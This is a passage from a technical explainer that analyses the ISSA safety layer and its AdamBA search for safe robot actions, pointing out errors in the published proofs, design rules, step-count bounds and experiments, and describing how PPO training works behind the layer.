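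On the wet floor, testing the limit does not help, because −5 locks the wheels. A smaller first step does not reliably help either. With a first step of 0.35, the fourth trial is −2.25, which is safe, but with 0.1 the trials go from −0.1 to −3.3 and skip the safe actions between −3 and −2 again. The gaps between trials grow in proportion to the distance covered, so they are wide far from the nominal action, whatever the first step. AdamBA is certain not to jump over a stretch of safe actions only if the stretch is at least as long as its distance from the nominal action plus the first step. On the wet floor, the stretch is 1 long and begins 5 from the nominal action, so AdamBA can miss it.

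### Restarting the step on every ray

Implementing the algorithm exactly as printed will cause problems, because the listings in both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 paper do not reset β when AdamBA moves to the next direction. They set β once, before the first direction, and double it as the search goes on.

In the first worked search, suppose that the randomly drawn directions are up, up and down, in that order. Along the first ray, the search tests 3.5 and 4.5 and then leaves the range, with β now at 2. Along the second, it tests 5, doubles β to 4 and leaves the range again. The third ray points in the right direction, but the first step is now 4, so the search tests −1. It then doubles β to 8 and lands at −9, outside the range. It would have found the edge if β had been reset to 0.5 for this ray.

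The missing reset is almost certainly an oversight in the listing. Zhao and colleagues describe the searches along different directions as independent of each other, which is true only if each one starts with its own step. He, in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)*, the code released with the 2021 paper, also provides a setting for the number of processors that sample in parallel, 16 in the example command. Measurements in the 2025 paper point the same way. For the wheeled robot, about 45 to 49 percent of the rays found a safe action, whether the researchers used 5, 10, 20 or 40 directions. If the step had carried over from ray to ray, the share should have dropped as β outgrew the range. (It does drop, to 26 percent, with 100 directions, for which they offer no explanation.)

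The listing also returns the end points of rays that left the range of actions the motors can perform. ISSA would then treat those end points as safe candidates and never start its second phase. The instruction to discard those rays appears only in the accompanying text.

### Choosing the number of directions

Zhao and colleagues single out the number of search directions, m, as the setting critical to the quality of the result. They trained agents with 3, 5 and 10 directions to reach goals among four hazards. Agents with 3 directions earned 74 percent of the return earned with 10, and agents with 5 earned 83 percent. The return stopped improving above 10 directions, while the computing time kept growing in proportion to m.

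With two controls, this is about what geometry predicts. If the edge is flat and the range limits do not interfere, the best of ten random directions is typically 12 degrees off the shortest route, which makes the ray only 2 percent longer than that route. Ten evenly spaced directions would do better, because the nearest would be 9 degrees off on average and at most 18 degrees off, where the ray is 5 percent longer. The 2025 paper also advises drawing new directions periodically to avoid a lasting bias. The printed algorithm draws a new set every time the first phase runs.

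Zhao and colleagues add that with infinitely many directions, ISSA would reach every point on the edge and so find the best action. This holds only if the steps never jump over an edge. On the wet floor, the first phase has only two directions to try, and with a first step of 0.5 both fail no matter how often it draws them. Also, where a ray crosses several edges, AdamBA returns only one of them, which may not be the nearest.

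For a simulated four-legged robot with 12 controls, the researchers chose 20 search directions. In 200 test searches, the first phase found at least one safe action 80 percent of the time with 3 directions, 98 percent with 20, and every time with 100. For the wheeled robot, it found one in 96 percent of searches with 3 directions and in all of them with 5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for the search does not necessarily grow exponentially with the number of controls.

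That conclusion concerns finding any safe action, and they note that an action counted as a success may still be far from the nominal action. With 12 controls, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the shortest route. If the edge is flat and the range does not interfere, the best of 20 random directions is typically about 59 degrees off that route, which makes the correction almost twice as large as necessary. A direction within 30 degrees would limit the excess to 15 percent, but the layer would need more than 10,000 random directions for an even chance of finding one.

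## How many queries the search can take

When the first phase of ISSA finds no safe action, the second tests finer and finer grids of actions until it finds one. The printed algorithm has no other stopping condition, so we need a proof that the search ends. In a proposition in the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues state that if the set of safe actions is not empty, ISSA finds a safe action at the edge of that set after a finite number of iterations. The proposition concerns queries within a single control step, not finite-time convergence of the robot's state.

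### The proof

The proof first shows that a fine enough grid includes a safe action. Zhao and colleagues start from the claim that a nonempty safe action set contains a cube with some side length s greater than zero. (With one control the cube is an interval, and with two it is a square.) If neighbouring grid points are less than s apart, the cube cannot fit between them, so at least one point lies inside it. The layer has no value for s, but if it keeps halving the spacing, the spacing eventually drops below s.

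Every line search ends, because doubling the step soon carries the search out of the control's range, and bisection halves the bracket until it is narrower than the tolerance. For a control that runs from −5 to 5, with a first step of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, a ray allows at most four doubling trials. The widest possible bracket is then 4, which takes seven bisections, so one ray needs at most 11 queries. A tolerance a thousand times finer would add only ten queries.

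A search along the line between the nominal action and the anchor always finds an edge. If the search from the nominal action finds nothing, the search back from the anchor reaches a known unsafe action on its first trial, as in the wet-floor example.

The arguments about line searches hold for any simulator, even one whose output jumps. The claim about the cube does not always hold.

### A safe action without a cube

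Consider the example robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second, a braking limit of −5 metres per second squared and n = 1. If it approaches an obstacle head-on at full speed, φ changes at the rate 1 + k·a. Once φ reaches zero, the safe accelerations are those from −5 to −1/k:

| k | Safe accelerations | Width | Grid points that are sure to hit an interval this wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | −5 to −2 | 3 | 5 |
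| 0.25 s | −5 to −4 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.2 s | −5 only | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column assumes evenly spaced points from −5 to 5. With k = 0.2, the design rule holds with equality and the safe action set is not empty, but it contains no interval. If the robot can also turn, the safe actions are full braking combined with any turn rate, so they form a line segment, which contains no square.

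A grid that includes the end points of the range would still find −5 at once, but only because the safe action is at an end. Suppose instead the command runs from −1 (full throttle) to 1 (full brake pressure), and the brakes grip hardest at a command of two thirds, which produces exactly −5. Beyond that, the wheels begin to slip. Repeatedly halving the grid spacing produces halves, quarters, eighths and so on, but never two thirds, so the second phase never finds the safe action.

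A robot is unlikely to be in exactly this state, but nearby states can require many queries. With k = 0.2 and a head-on approach at speed v, the safe accelerations form an interval of width 5(1 − v). At 0.99 metres per second the width is 0.05, and a grid needs 201 points to be sure of hitting an interval this wide. At 0.999 metres per second it needs 2,001. The search finishes from each of these states, but no fixed number of queries is enough for all of them.

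This borderline value of k is the one Zhao and colleagues recommend for the sake of reward.

### What regularity covers

In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues require the safe set to be regular. A nonempty regular set has an interior and so contains a cube, but the safe set consists of states, and the proof needs a cube of actions. In the example, the safe set is regular, and the safe action set with k = 0.2 still has no interior.

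If the condition applied to the safe action set in every state, the claim about the cube would be true, and the borderline k would fail the condition. The 2024 preprint by Zhao and colleagues uses a looser condition that rules out only isolated points. This would not guarantee the claim even if it applied to the safe action set, because the line segment of full-braking actions satisfies it.

### A margin that fixes the size of the cube

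Choosing k slightly above the limit repairs the proof. With n = 1, an approaching robot can then safely use any acceleration from a_min to −v_max/k, as long as it does not turn towards the obstacle. If the robot is moving away or sideways, any acceleration from zero to a_max is safe with the same restriction on turning. So in every state, the safe combinations of acceleration and turn rate include a rectangle of at least a fixed size.

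The layer searches over motor commands, so the repair also needs a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much a change in command can change the robot's motion. Suppose changing each control by at most s changes the acceleration and the turn rate by at most L·s each. Let c be the side of the largest square that fits in the rectangle, and take a command that produces the centre of that square. Every command within c/(2L) of it in each control is also safe, because the resulting motion stays inside the square. Part of this neighbourhood may lie outside the motors' range, but the rest contains a cube with a side of at least c/(2L), and this bound is the same in every state.

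For the example robot with k = 0.25, the safe accelerations span at least 1. If the safe turn rates also span at least 1, and L is 1, the cube has a side of at least 0.5. A grid with a spacing of 0.5 has 21 points per control, so with two controls, 441 queries are enough in any state. At full speed, the margin makes φ reach zero at 0.41 metres from the obstacle instead of 0.36.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the simulator's function f is Lipschitz, but the later versions do not list this among their assumptions. The assumption excludes some systems. On the wet floor described in the last section, a tiny change of command locks the wheels, so no finite Lipschitz constant L exists.

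For a wheeled robot near stationary obstacles, the layer hardly needs a grid. The proof that a safe action exists also shows what it is, which is to brake fully in a straight line if the obstacle is getting closer and otherwise to keep going at constant speed. A designer who has measured a_min knows which command brakes hardest, so the layer could query these two actions first and use whichever passes as its anchor. This works even with k = 0.2. It is harder to do for a legged robot, because its hardest braking takes a different combination of joint commands in every posture.

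### Counting the grid points

Zhao and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of grid queries. For each control, they divide the width of the safe action set by the grid spacing and round up, then multiply the results together. But the layer has no information about the location or width of that set, so it has to cover the whole range of the motors.

With k = 0.25, the safe accelerations run from −5 to −4, an interval of width 1. For a spacing of 0.8, the printed bound is 2, and the proof requires the count to be below that, so one query should be enough. But a layer that starts at +5 and works downward reaches its first safe action, −4.6, on the 13th query. If the safe set is a single interval and the spacing is just below its width, the printed bound is 2 however little of the range the interval fills.

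Replacing the width of the safe set with the width of the range gives a correct bound, but the bound grows quickly with the number of controls. A grid with 20 points per control takes 400 queries for two controls and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. Even with 4 points per control, twelve controls take about 16.8 million queries.

These are worst cases, because the search stops at the first safe point. If half of the actions are safe, it will usually stop after a few queries, whatever the number of controls. In one passage, Zhao and colleagues describe the second phase as random sampling, which behaves similarly, taking 1/p queries on average if a share p of the actions is safe. But random sampling has no upper limit on the number of queries, so the proposition would hold only with probability one, and only if p is above zero.

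### Measured times and success rates

The first phase avoids this growth by testing only m rays, with a few queries each. Zhao and colleagues also timed this phase in the 200 test searches per robot mentioned in the last section. Point, a wheeled robot with two controls, and Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve, both had to reach goals near a single circular hazard. Success again means finding at least one safe action.

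| Directions (m) | Point: mean time | Point: success | Doggo: mean time | Doggo: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 s | 96.2% | 0.068 s | 80.2% |
| 5 | 0.038 s | 100% | 0.116 s | 90.3% |
| 10 | 0.076 s | 100% | 0.228 s | 92.5% |
| 20 | 0.160 s | 100% | 0.461 s | 98.1% |
| 40 | 0.302 s | 100% | 0.910 s | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.737 s | 100% | 2.190 s | 100% |

The search normally used 10 directions for Point and 20 for Doggo, and it took about six times as long for Doggo. Doubling the number of directions accounts for a factor of two, and the rest is because each direction takes three times as long to simulate for Doggo.

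The number of controls matters so little here because safe actions were plentiful. With 20 directions, Doggo's search found 10.7 safe actions on average, so just over half of the directions succeeded. If the safe actions fill roughly a half-space, a random direction has a similar chance of reaching them however many controls the robot has.

Some states are much harder than average. If every ray had the same 53 percent chance of finding a safe action in every state, all 20 would fail together in about two of every ten million searches, but they failed together in 1.9 percent of searches. The failures must be concentrated in states where few directions lead to a safe action. In those states the layer falls back on its grid, which takes the most queries when there are twelve controls.

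Point's results differ from chance in the opposite way. With 3 directions, 40 percent of the rays succeeded, so if the directions were random and independent, all three should have failed in at least 22 percent of searches. All three failed in only 4 percent. Evenly spaced directions would explain this, since any arc wider than 120 degrees contains at least one of them. The tested program may therefore have differed from the printed one, which draws its directions at random.

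The times in the table also seem to leave out the second phase. Doggo's search took about 0.023 seconds per direction for every value of m, including m = 3, where a fifth of the searches should have gone on to the grid search. If each grid search had taken even 0.1 seconds, the mean for m = 3 would have been about 0.09 seconds instead of 0.068. Zhao and colleagues report no separate time for the second phase, but they warn that it may be too slow for real-time control and recommend parallel processing to prevent jerky movements.

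If a ray takes ten queries on average, one query takes roughly 0.8 milliseconds for Point and 2.3 for Doggo. At those rates, a grid of 400 actions would take about 0.3 seconds for Point, and a full grid with 4 points per control would take nearly 11 hours for Doggo.

### Buying better corrections with more time

Searching in more directions also raises the agent's return, up to about 10 directions. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues compared that gain with the search time, averaging over 100 searches and five random seeds. All values are relative to those for m = 10.

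| Directions (m) | Search time | Part of it spent simulating | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.297 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.504 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Increasing the number of directions from 5 to 10 doubled the time and raised the return by 21 percent. Running the simulator took more than 98 percent of the time, so a simulator ten times as fast would make the whole search about nine times as fast. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the physics engine with a learned model, but the safety layer would have to allow for that model's errors.

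The search can also run in parallel, since no ray depends on another. With 20 processors, Doggo's first phase would take as long as its slowest ray, probably a few hundredths of a second instead of 0.461 seconds.

To test harder cases, Zhao and colleagues built a toy problem in which half of each control's range is safe. A quarter of all actions are safe with two controls, but only one in 4,096 with twelve. As they increased the number of directions exponentially, the parallel version took nearly the same time. They took this as a sign that AdamBA can scale to systems with many controls.

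Parallel computing spreads the work over more hardware, but the total work in this test still grows exponentially with the number of controls. Suppose the safe half is the upper half of every range and the nominal action is near the centre. A ray then reaches the safe actions only if it points upward in all twelve controls, which happens once in 4,096 draws. A search with Doggo's usual 20 directions would succeed about 0.5 percent of the time. Finding one safe action would take 4,096 directions on average, and running them all at once would require 4,096 copies of the simulator.

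### Finite is not a deadline

The repaired proposition guarantees that a search will end if a safe action exists, but a robot also needs the search to end before its next action is due. An average Doggo search takes 0.461 seconds, in which time a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 46 centimetres. In Safety Gym this delay does no harm because the task pauses during the search. The layer tries out actions in the same simulator that runs the task, then restores the original state.

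The proposition also does not cover an empty safe action set. The robot caught between two approaching carts has no safe action, and ISSA would refine its grid forever because it cannot distinguish an empty set from a small one. A practical program would need a time limit and a fallback, such as the queried action with the lowest φ.

If the cube size is known, a designer can work backward from the deadline. At 0.8 milliseconds per query, a control period of 0.1 seconds leaves time for about 125 queries. A grid of 11 by 11 points uses 121 of them and has a spacing of 1 on a range 10 wide. By the earlier argument with L = 1, this grid is sure to include a safe action if the safe accelerations and turn rates each span at least 2. For the example robot, this requires a k of at least 1/3 of a second, so φ reaches zero 0.49 metres from an obstacle instead of 0.36, and the robot brakes earlier.

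This calculation still uses the first design rule, which assumes a vanishingly short control period. No search could finish in a period that short, however few queries it made.

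## Allowing for a real control period

A real robot holds each action for a control period, perhaps 0.02 seconds, so it cannot react until the period ends. The second design rule, from the 2024 preprint by Zhao and colleagues, allows for this delay.

### Safe at first, unsafe by the end of the step

Take n = 1 and a robot that drives straight at a stationary obstacle with speed v and constant acceleration a. Over one control period, φ changes by

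dt·(v + k·a + a·dt/2)

The first two terms are φ̇ at the start of the step. The third appears because the speed changes during the step.

For the example robot (top speed 1 metre per second, braking and acceleration up to 5 metres per second squared), let k be 0.5 seconds and dt 0.02 seconds. Suppose the robot approaches at 0.8 metres per second with φ = −0.04, and the agent proposes full acceleration. This would be allowed if control were instant. Over a real step, φ rises by 0.067, from −0.04 to 0.027.

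Actions at the edge of the safe action set can fail more subtly. A robot that retreats at 0.2 metres per second while braking at 0.4 metres per second squared has φ̇ = 0 at the start of the step. Its retreat then slows, so φ rises by 0.00008 in 0.02 seconds. In 0.1 seconds φ would rise 25 times as much, because the rise grows with the square of the period. If the robot is instead braking as it approaches the obstacle, φ falls slightly more than its initial rate would give.

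ISSA's safety test already catches both failures, as long as each query simulates the whole control period. Zhao and colleagues built a toy problem to show what happens when a query simulates less. A simulated robot drives forward at constant speed on a plane with one circular obstacle, and the safety layer corrects its speed and turn rate for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. In one run, the layer simulated each candidate action for the full 0.01 seconds. In the other, it simulated only 0.00001 seconds, close to the instant-control limit, although the robot still held each chosen action for 0.01 seconds. φ fell steadily to below zero in the first run, but jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60 in the second.

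The toy problem uses a different safety index, which is positive when the line along the robot's heading passes too close to the obstacle. Driving straight doesn't move that line, so only turning changes the index. Turning away from the obstacle lowers the index until the robot faces sideways, and turning further raises it again. A fast enough turn could therefore pass a check over 0.00001 seconds but fail one over 0.01 seconds. The test is a single run with one obstacle, so it shows that the error can be large but not how often that happens.

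Researchers who use control barrier functions have met the same problem. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that meeting the continuous-time condition only at the sampling instants does not guarantee safety, and adds a margin that bounds the error within a step. A larger margin requires stronger control, so the designer wants the smallest margin that still covers the error. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) is closer to ISSA because it drops the derivative and constrains the change from one sample to the next, with a buffer for what happens between samples. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead accepts small violations and proves that the system stays inside a slightly enlarged set if the error from holding an action is small enough.

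### The rule for a finite step

The second rule fixes n at 1 and has three parts:

- σ must be larger than the greatest distance by which the robot can approach an obstacle in one control period.
- k and a new positive constant η0 must satisfy (η0/dt + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}.
- At each step, the layer sets η = η0·|cos α|, where α is again the angle between heading and obstacle.

In the example, the robot covers at most 0.02 metres per period, so σ must exceed 0.02. The earlier value of 0.01 is too small, but 0.03 is large enough. With k = 0.5, the second condition becomes η0/0.02 + 1 ≤ 2.5, so η0 can be at most 0.03.

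If η0 were zero, the second condition would reduce to the first design rule with n = 1, plus a matching demand on forward acceleration. A positive η0 requires a k strictly above that limit, which here is 0.2 seconds. The designer pays for faster convergence by making the robot slow down farther from obstacles:

| k | Largest η0 | Distance at which φ reaches zero, head-on at full speed | Most steps needed to lower φ from 0.1 to zero, head-on |
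|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.005 m | 0.43 m | 20 |
| 0.3 s | 0.01 m | 0.48 m | 10 |
| 0.5 s | 0.03 m | 0.68 m | 4 |
| 1 s | 0.08 m | 1.18 m | 2 |

Using the largest η0 is unwise. In a head-on approach at full speed with φ well above zero, η0 = 0.03 leaves only accelerations from −5 to −4.90, and the search may need many queries to find one. Halving η0 raises the upper limit to −3.43.

### Why a safe action exists

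The proof considers one obstacle and sets the turn rate to zero. For φ to fall by η in one step, the acceleration must then satisfy

−a·cos α ≥ (η/dt + v·cos α + a·cos α·dt/2) / k

If the robot is getting closer, cos α is positive. Because η is proportional to |cos α|, every term contains the same factor and it cancels, which leaves

−a ≥ (η0/dt + v + a·dt/2) / k

The robot brakes fully, so a is negative and the last term only makes the requirement easier to meet. Dropping that term and using v_max as the worst-case speed gives the second condition of the rule. In the example, full braking from top speed lowers φ by 0.031 in one step, slightly more than the 0.03 required.

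In the proof, a robot that is moving away speeds up. An acceleration of η0/(k·dt) is enough, which is 3 metres per second squared in the example. The rule requires 5 because it applies one condition to both cases.

Without the factor |cos α|, the argument would fail for a robot that faces sideways to the obstacle. Braking and speeding up have almost no immediate effect on that robot's distance to the obstacle, so the robot could not lower φ by a fixed amount.

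The proof again allows only one critical obstacle at a time, but "critical" now covers more states. Let Δφ be the most that φ can change in one step, about 0.08 in the example. An obstacle is critical once its φ reaches −Δφ, because φ could otherwise cross zero while the layer is correcting for another obstacle. At full speed this happens 0.76 metres from the obstacle, so a designer would have to place fixed obstacles with their centres about 1.5 metres apart to rule out conflicts. With instant control and k = 0.2, the figure was 0.72 metres.

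### Why the robot cannot step over the boundary

If φ starts at or below zero, it never becomes positive as long as a safe action exists and the search finds it. The proof must still show that the robot stays out of the forbidden zone, and it uses σ to do so.

If the robot is more than σ outside the zone, it cannot reach the zone within one step. If it is closer than that, φ ≤ 0 implies that its distance to the obstacle is increasing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the distance must be larger at the next step, but this does not follow from the current state's φ ≤ 0 alone, since a strong enough action could reverse the motion partway through the step. The safety test also requires φ ≤ 0 at the next state, so a robot that is still within σ of the zone must be moving away then too. If it moves in a straight line with constant acceleration, it must therefore move away throughout the step.

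The theorem covers only the sampled states, but for straight-line motion this argument also covers the time between them if σ is larger than v_max·dt. ISSA's margin therefore serves much the same purpose as the buffer in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*.

For practical use, Zhao and colleagues also suggest a stricter test, which subtracts a fixed amount σ* from the permitted φ. For a robot that starts with φ ≤ −σ*, this is the same as using a larger σ. But when φ is well above zero, it must fall by an extra σ* at every step to pass the stricter test, and the rule for η0 doesn't account for that.

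### How long the control period can be

The theorem also limits the control period:

a_min/2 + v_max/(4·dt) > (a_m + v_max·w_m)·(−a_min/v_max + w_m)·dt

Here a_m and w_m are the largest magnitudes of the acceleration and the turn rate. If the example robot's turn rate lies between −3 and 3 radians per second, this becomes

−2.5 + 0.25/dt > 64·dt

The condition holds at 0.02 seconds, where the left side is 10 and the right side is 1.28, but fails at 0.1 seconds, where they are 0 and 6.4. The two sides are equal at about 0.046 seconds. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say in their list of contributions that the convergence guarantee applies "with any sampling time step".

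The condition ensures that a robot moving at half its top speed or faster can turn away from an obstacle without φ rising. Turning away lowers φ at first, and under the condition, the errors that build up over the step are too small to cancel that decrease.

A robot that fails the condition can still be safe, because the printed proof uses the condition only for convergence. At 0.1 seconds, the argument for forward invariance still applies, with σ above 0.1. The limit is conservative because it assumes the smallest k that the first design rule permits. Using the actual k of 0.5 changes the 64 to 40 and the limit to 0.054 seconds.

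### A robot that circles forever

Setting η = η0·|cos α| guarantees a safe action, but it also lets the robot circle an obstacle forever without φ falling. Suppose the example robot, with d_min = 0.15 and σ = 0.03, circles at a distance of 0.16 metres. It faces exactly sideways, so cos α and η are both zero. Its distance does not change, so φ stays at 0.03 + 0.15 − 0.16 = 0.02. With η at zero, the test requires only that φ not rise, so every step passes. The robot is outside the forbidden zone, but it never enters the smaller set that the theorem is about. It could also circle inside the forbidden zone in the same way.

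The convergence trigger, CTrigger, checks for this after ISSA has chosen an action. It intervenes only if φ is positive and |cos α| is below a threshold, in one of two ways:

1. If the robot is slower than half its top speed, CTrigger looks for a safe action with at least half the available acceleration. The robot speeds up if cos α is negative and brakes if it is zero or positive.
2. If the robot is faster, CTrigger looks for a safe action with a turn rate of at least half of w_trigger, a turn rate that the robot can always reach at such speeds.

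The second step stops the robot from circling the obstacle. If a robot facing sideways turns toward the obstacle, it starts to approach it and φ rises, so only turning away passes the safety test. The robot's path then points outward, cos α is no longer near zero, and ISSA again requires φ to fall.

Speed matters because turning barely changes a slow robot's distance and does not change a stationary robot's distance at all. Sometimes speeding up is enough, because the robot's path widens when it moves too fast for its steering. If its steering is limited to 3 radians per second, for example, it can circle at a radius of 0.16 metres only below 0.48 metres per second.

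The threshold is half of Δmin, the smallest change in cos α that such a turn can produce in one step, or √3/2 if that is smaller. One turn therefore takes a robot from below the threshold to above it. In the example, with w_trigger = 3, the slowest permitted turn is 1.5 radians per second, or 0.03 radians per step. Δmin is then about 0.0146, and CTrigger acts only when the robot is within about 0.4 degrees of facing sideways.

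CTrigger samples actions uniformly and takes one that qualifies, so the action it takes may be far from the nominal one. Zhao and colleagues chose the factor of one half from experience. Requiring a stronger turn or acceleration would end the circling sooner, but the layer would need more samples to find a safe action that strong.

They estimated w_trigger and Δmin by sampling in the simulator. For Δmin, they simulated approaches at various angles and took the smallest change they recorded. The true minimum may be smaller, and then a single turn might not clear the threshold. A designer who relies on the theorem should leave a margin for this.

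### The theorem and its step count

Zhao and colleagues state the result as a single theorem. Under the assumptions above, ISSA with CTrigger keeps a robot that starts in the set of safe states with φ ≤ 0 inside that set, and brings a robot that starts outside it into the set in finite time. For the second part, they bound the number of steps until φ is no longer positive by

φ(start) / (η0·min{√3/2, Δmin/2}) × (v_max/min{−a_min, a_max} + 1)

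The first factor is the number of times φ must fall by the smallest amount ISSA requires when φ is above the threshold. The second is meant to be the number of steps that can pass between two such falls, while CTrigger gains speed and then turns.

The units do not match. Speed divided by acceleration is a time in seconds, yet the formula adds it to one step. The example robot needs 0.2 seconds to reach half its top speed from rest at half its acceleration. That is 10 steps of 0.02 seconds, which the formula counts as 0.2 steps. The preprint and the journal version share the slip. Dividing the term by dt corrects it:

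φ(start) / (η0·min{√3/2, Δmin/2}) × (v_max/(min{−a_min, a_max}·dt) + 1)

When φ starts at 0.1 and η0 = 0.03, the first factor is about 456. The printed second factor is 1.2, which gives 548 steps, or 11 seconds. The corrected second factor is 11, which gives about 5,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

This still leaves out the case where cos α is zero or positive. CTrigger then brakes, so a robot just below half its top speed has to stop before it can gain speed in reverse. That can take 20 steps instead of 10, which nearly doubles the bound.

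Neither correction affects the claim that convergence takes finite time. The bound is also very pessimistic, because it assumes the robot keeps returning to an almost exactly sideways heading. In a head-on approach with the same η0, φ falls from 0.1 to zero in four steps.

The count stops when φ reaches zero, but the robot may still be inside the forbidden zone. If it is, it must be moving away at more than σ/k, here 0.06 metres per second, so a robot 10 centimetres inside leaves within another 1.7 seconds.

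### What has to stay constant during a step

The theorem assumes that the relative acceleration and relative turn rate stay constant within each control period. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a zero-order hold, the usual practice of keeping a controller's command fixed until the next update. But the motion relative to the obstacle can still change while the command is fixed.

When a robot drives straight past a stationary obstacle, the relative turn rate is v·sin α/d. At a speed v of 1 metre per second, a distance d of 0.2 metres and an angle α of 45 degrees, this is 3.5 radians per second. One control period later it has risen 15 percent, to 4.1, although the theorem assumes it stays constant during the period.

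Both values also exceed the limit of 3 that the example assumed. At the edge of the forbidden zone, 0.15 metres from the centre, a robot at full speed can reach 6.7 radians per second without steering and 9.7 with it. Using 9.7 lowers the upper limit on the control period from 0.046 to 0.029 seconds, so a period of 0.02 still passes. A robot that starts inside the zone can be even closer to the centre, and then no fixed limit holds. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues call the robot's motion around the obstacle bounded, but do not calculate the bound.

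The proof that a safe action exists requires α to stay constant, but such a robot cannot steer toward the obstacle fast enough to hold it there. Near a stationary obstacle this does little harm, because the drift in α carries the robot's path away from the obstacle and helps φ fall. But a moving obstacle can shift α in the harmful direction, and can also change speed halfway through a step.

The acceleration is not quite constant either. The wheeled robot's controller can take 6 milliseconds to reach a requested acceleration, which would be almost a third of a 0.02-second period. If the example robot's braking builds up evenly over that time, a full-braking step from top speed lowers φ by 0.023 instead of 0.031. With η0 = 0.03, no action would then pass the test, although the rule is supposed to guarantee that one exists. Because the simulator includes the delay, the layer would correctly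 reject every action, but it would have none to return. Setting η0 to 0.02 or less avoids this.

### A robot at rest

Constant acceleration is hardest to justify near a standstill. Suppose the example robot stands inside the forbidden zone, facing the obstacle. Since cos α is 1, φ must fall either by η0 or to zero, and in the proof the robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which from rest means driving backward. If it can do this, φ falls by 0.051 in one step, which is more than required.

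If the robot has stopped and cannot reverse, no action passes the test. Braking does nothing. Turning on the spot changes neither the robot's distance to the obstacle nor the rate of change of that distance, so φ stays the same, and driving forward raises φ. With η0 = 0.03, the same problem occurs when the robot is moving forward at less than about 0.06 metres per second, because it stops before φ has fallen far enough. The robot should turn around and drive out, but the turn fails the test.

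The assumptions leave it unclear whether the robot can reverse. They keep v between zero and v_max, which suggests that it only drives forward, but the proof requires that it can back away. The two are consistent if α is measured from the direction of travel. But then α jumps by 180 degrees whenever the robot reverses, and the turn rate is not constant during that step.

This affects only convergence. If φ ≤ 0, a robot standing still near a stationary obstacle can stay there, because standing still passes the test.

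A similar problem occurs at top speed. In a large forbidden zone, with d_min = 1 metre, a robot may still have a positive φ while retreating at its top speed of 1 metre per second. It cannot go faster, so φ falls by only 0.02 per step. If η0 is 0.03 and the robot is heading straight away from the obstacle, no action lowers φ enough to pass. Keeping η0 at or below v_max·dt prevents this.

### What each version proves and tests

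Zhao and colleagues prove only forward invariance in their 2021 conference paper, and they claim only that in the paper's own abstract. In the abstract they supply for the proceedings website, however, they also claim finite-time convergence, which they did not prove until 2024.

All three versions report an experiment on convergence. The researchers started a trained agent in an unsafe state, with and without the safety layer, and recorded the cost over 100 steps in each of 20 trials. With the layer, the agent reached the safe set within 100 steps. Without it, the cost fluctuated and did not settle at zero.

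In 2021 Zhao and colleagues reported this result for ISSA alone, which had no convergence guarantee. In the later versions they report it, in almost the same words, for ISSA with CTrigger. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that CTrigger makes a difference. An agent heading to a goal will usually drive out of a hazard eventually, and a layer that only prevents φ from rising may be enough to keep it from going back in. A test of CTrigger would have to start robots in states where they circle and compare runs with the trigger on and off.

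All 20 trials also began from the same unsafe state, so they show little about other starting points. Zhao and colleagues list only η = 0 for their Safety Gym experiments, but the theorem requires a positive η0. If the convergence test also used zero, it did not meet the conditions of the theorem it was meant to confirm.

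## Training a policy behind the safety layer

The theorems concern the actions that the layer returns. During training, those actions also affect what the agent learns, and so what it proposes next. To test this, Zhao and colleagues combined ISSA with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and named the result PPO-ISSA.

### One step of training

PPO trains two neural networks. The policy network takes the robot's sensor readings and returns the mean of a normal distribution over actions, from which the agent draws. The value network estimates the total reward to expect from the current state. One step of PPO-ISSA goes as follows:

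1. The agent draws a nominal action.
2. The layer queries the simulator with it. If the action fails the safety test, the layer searches for a safe one and substitutes it.
3. The environment carries out the resulting action for one control period and returns the next state and the reward.
4. The program stores the state, an action, the probability of that action and the reward.

After 30,000 steps, PPO updates the policy. For each stored action, it calculates the advantage, which is how much better things went afterwards than the value network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. To keep each update small, PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once an update moves this ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further doesn't improve PPO's objective.

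The reward in step 3 comes from the action the robot carried out. If the agent proposes speeding up towards a wall and the safety layer makes the robot brake instead, the agent receives the reward for braking, with no extra penalty for the proposal.

The layer makes training slower. A search with ten directions takes 0.076 seconds for the wheeled robot, so if a quarter of the proposals fail the test, the searches add about ten minutes to each batch of 30,000 steps.

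### Rewinding the simulator

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine. For each query, the program saves the current state, runs MuJoCo forward with the candidate action, computes φ from the result and restores the saved state. The real step uses the same physics, so the layer's predictions are exact.

Another simulator can replace MuJoCo only if the program can restore everything that affects the next step. Restoring only positions and velocities can give a slightly different result, because a motor controller may keep internal state between steps and MuJoCo's contact solver starts from its previous solution.

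A query must also leave the task's own state unchanged. In the Goal task, the reward at each step is the reduction in the distance to the goal since the last step, plus a bonus for arriving. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the goal and a query moves it to 0.98 metres. If the program restores the robot but leaves 0.98 as the stored distance, a real step to 0.98 metres gives a reward of 0 instead of 0.02. The environment also moves the goal to a random place whenever the robot reaches it, and a query must not trigger this.

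If the simulator includes random disturbances, restoring the random number generator after a query makes the real step repeat the disturbance that the query revealed, an advantage no physical robot has. If the generator is not restored, the real step differs from the prediction. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming deterministic dynamics.

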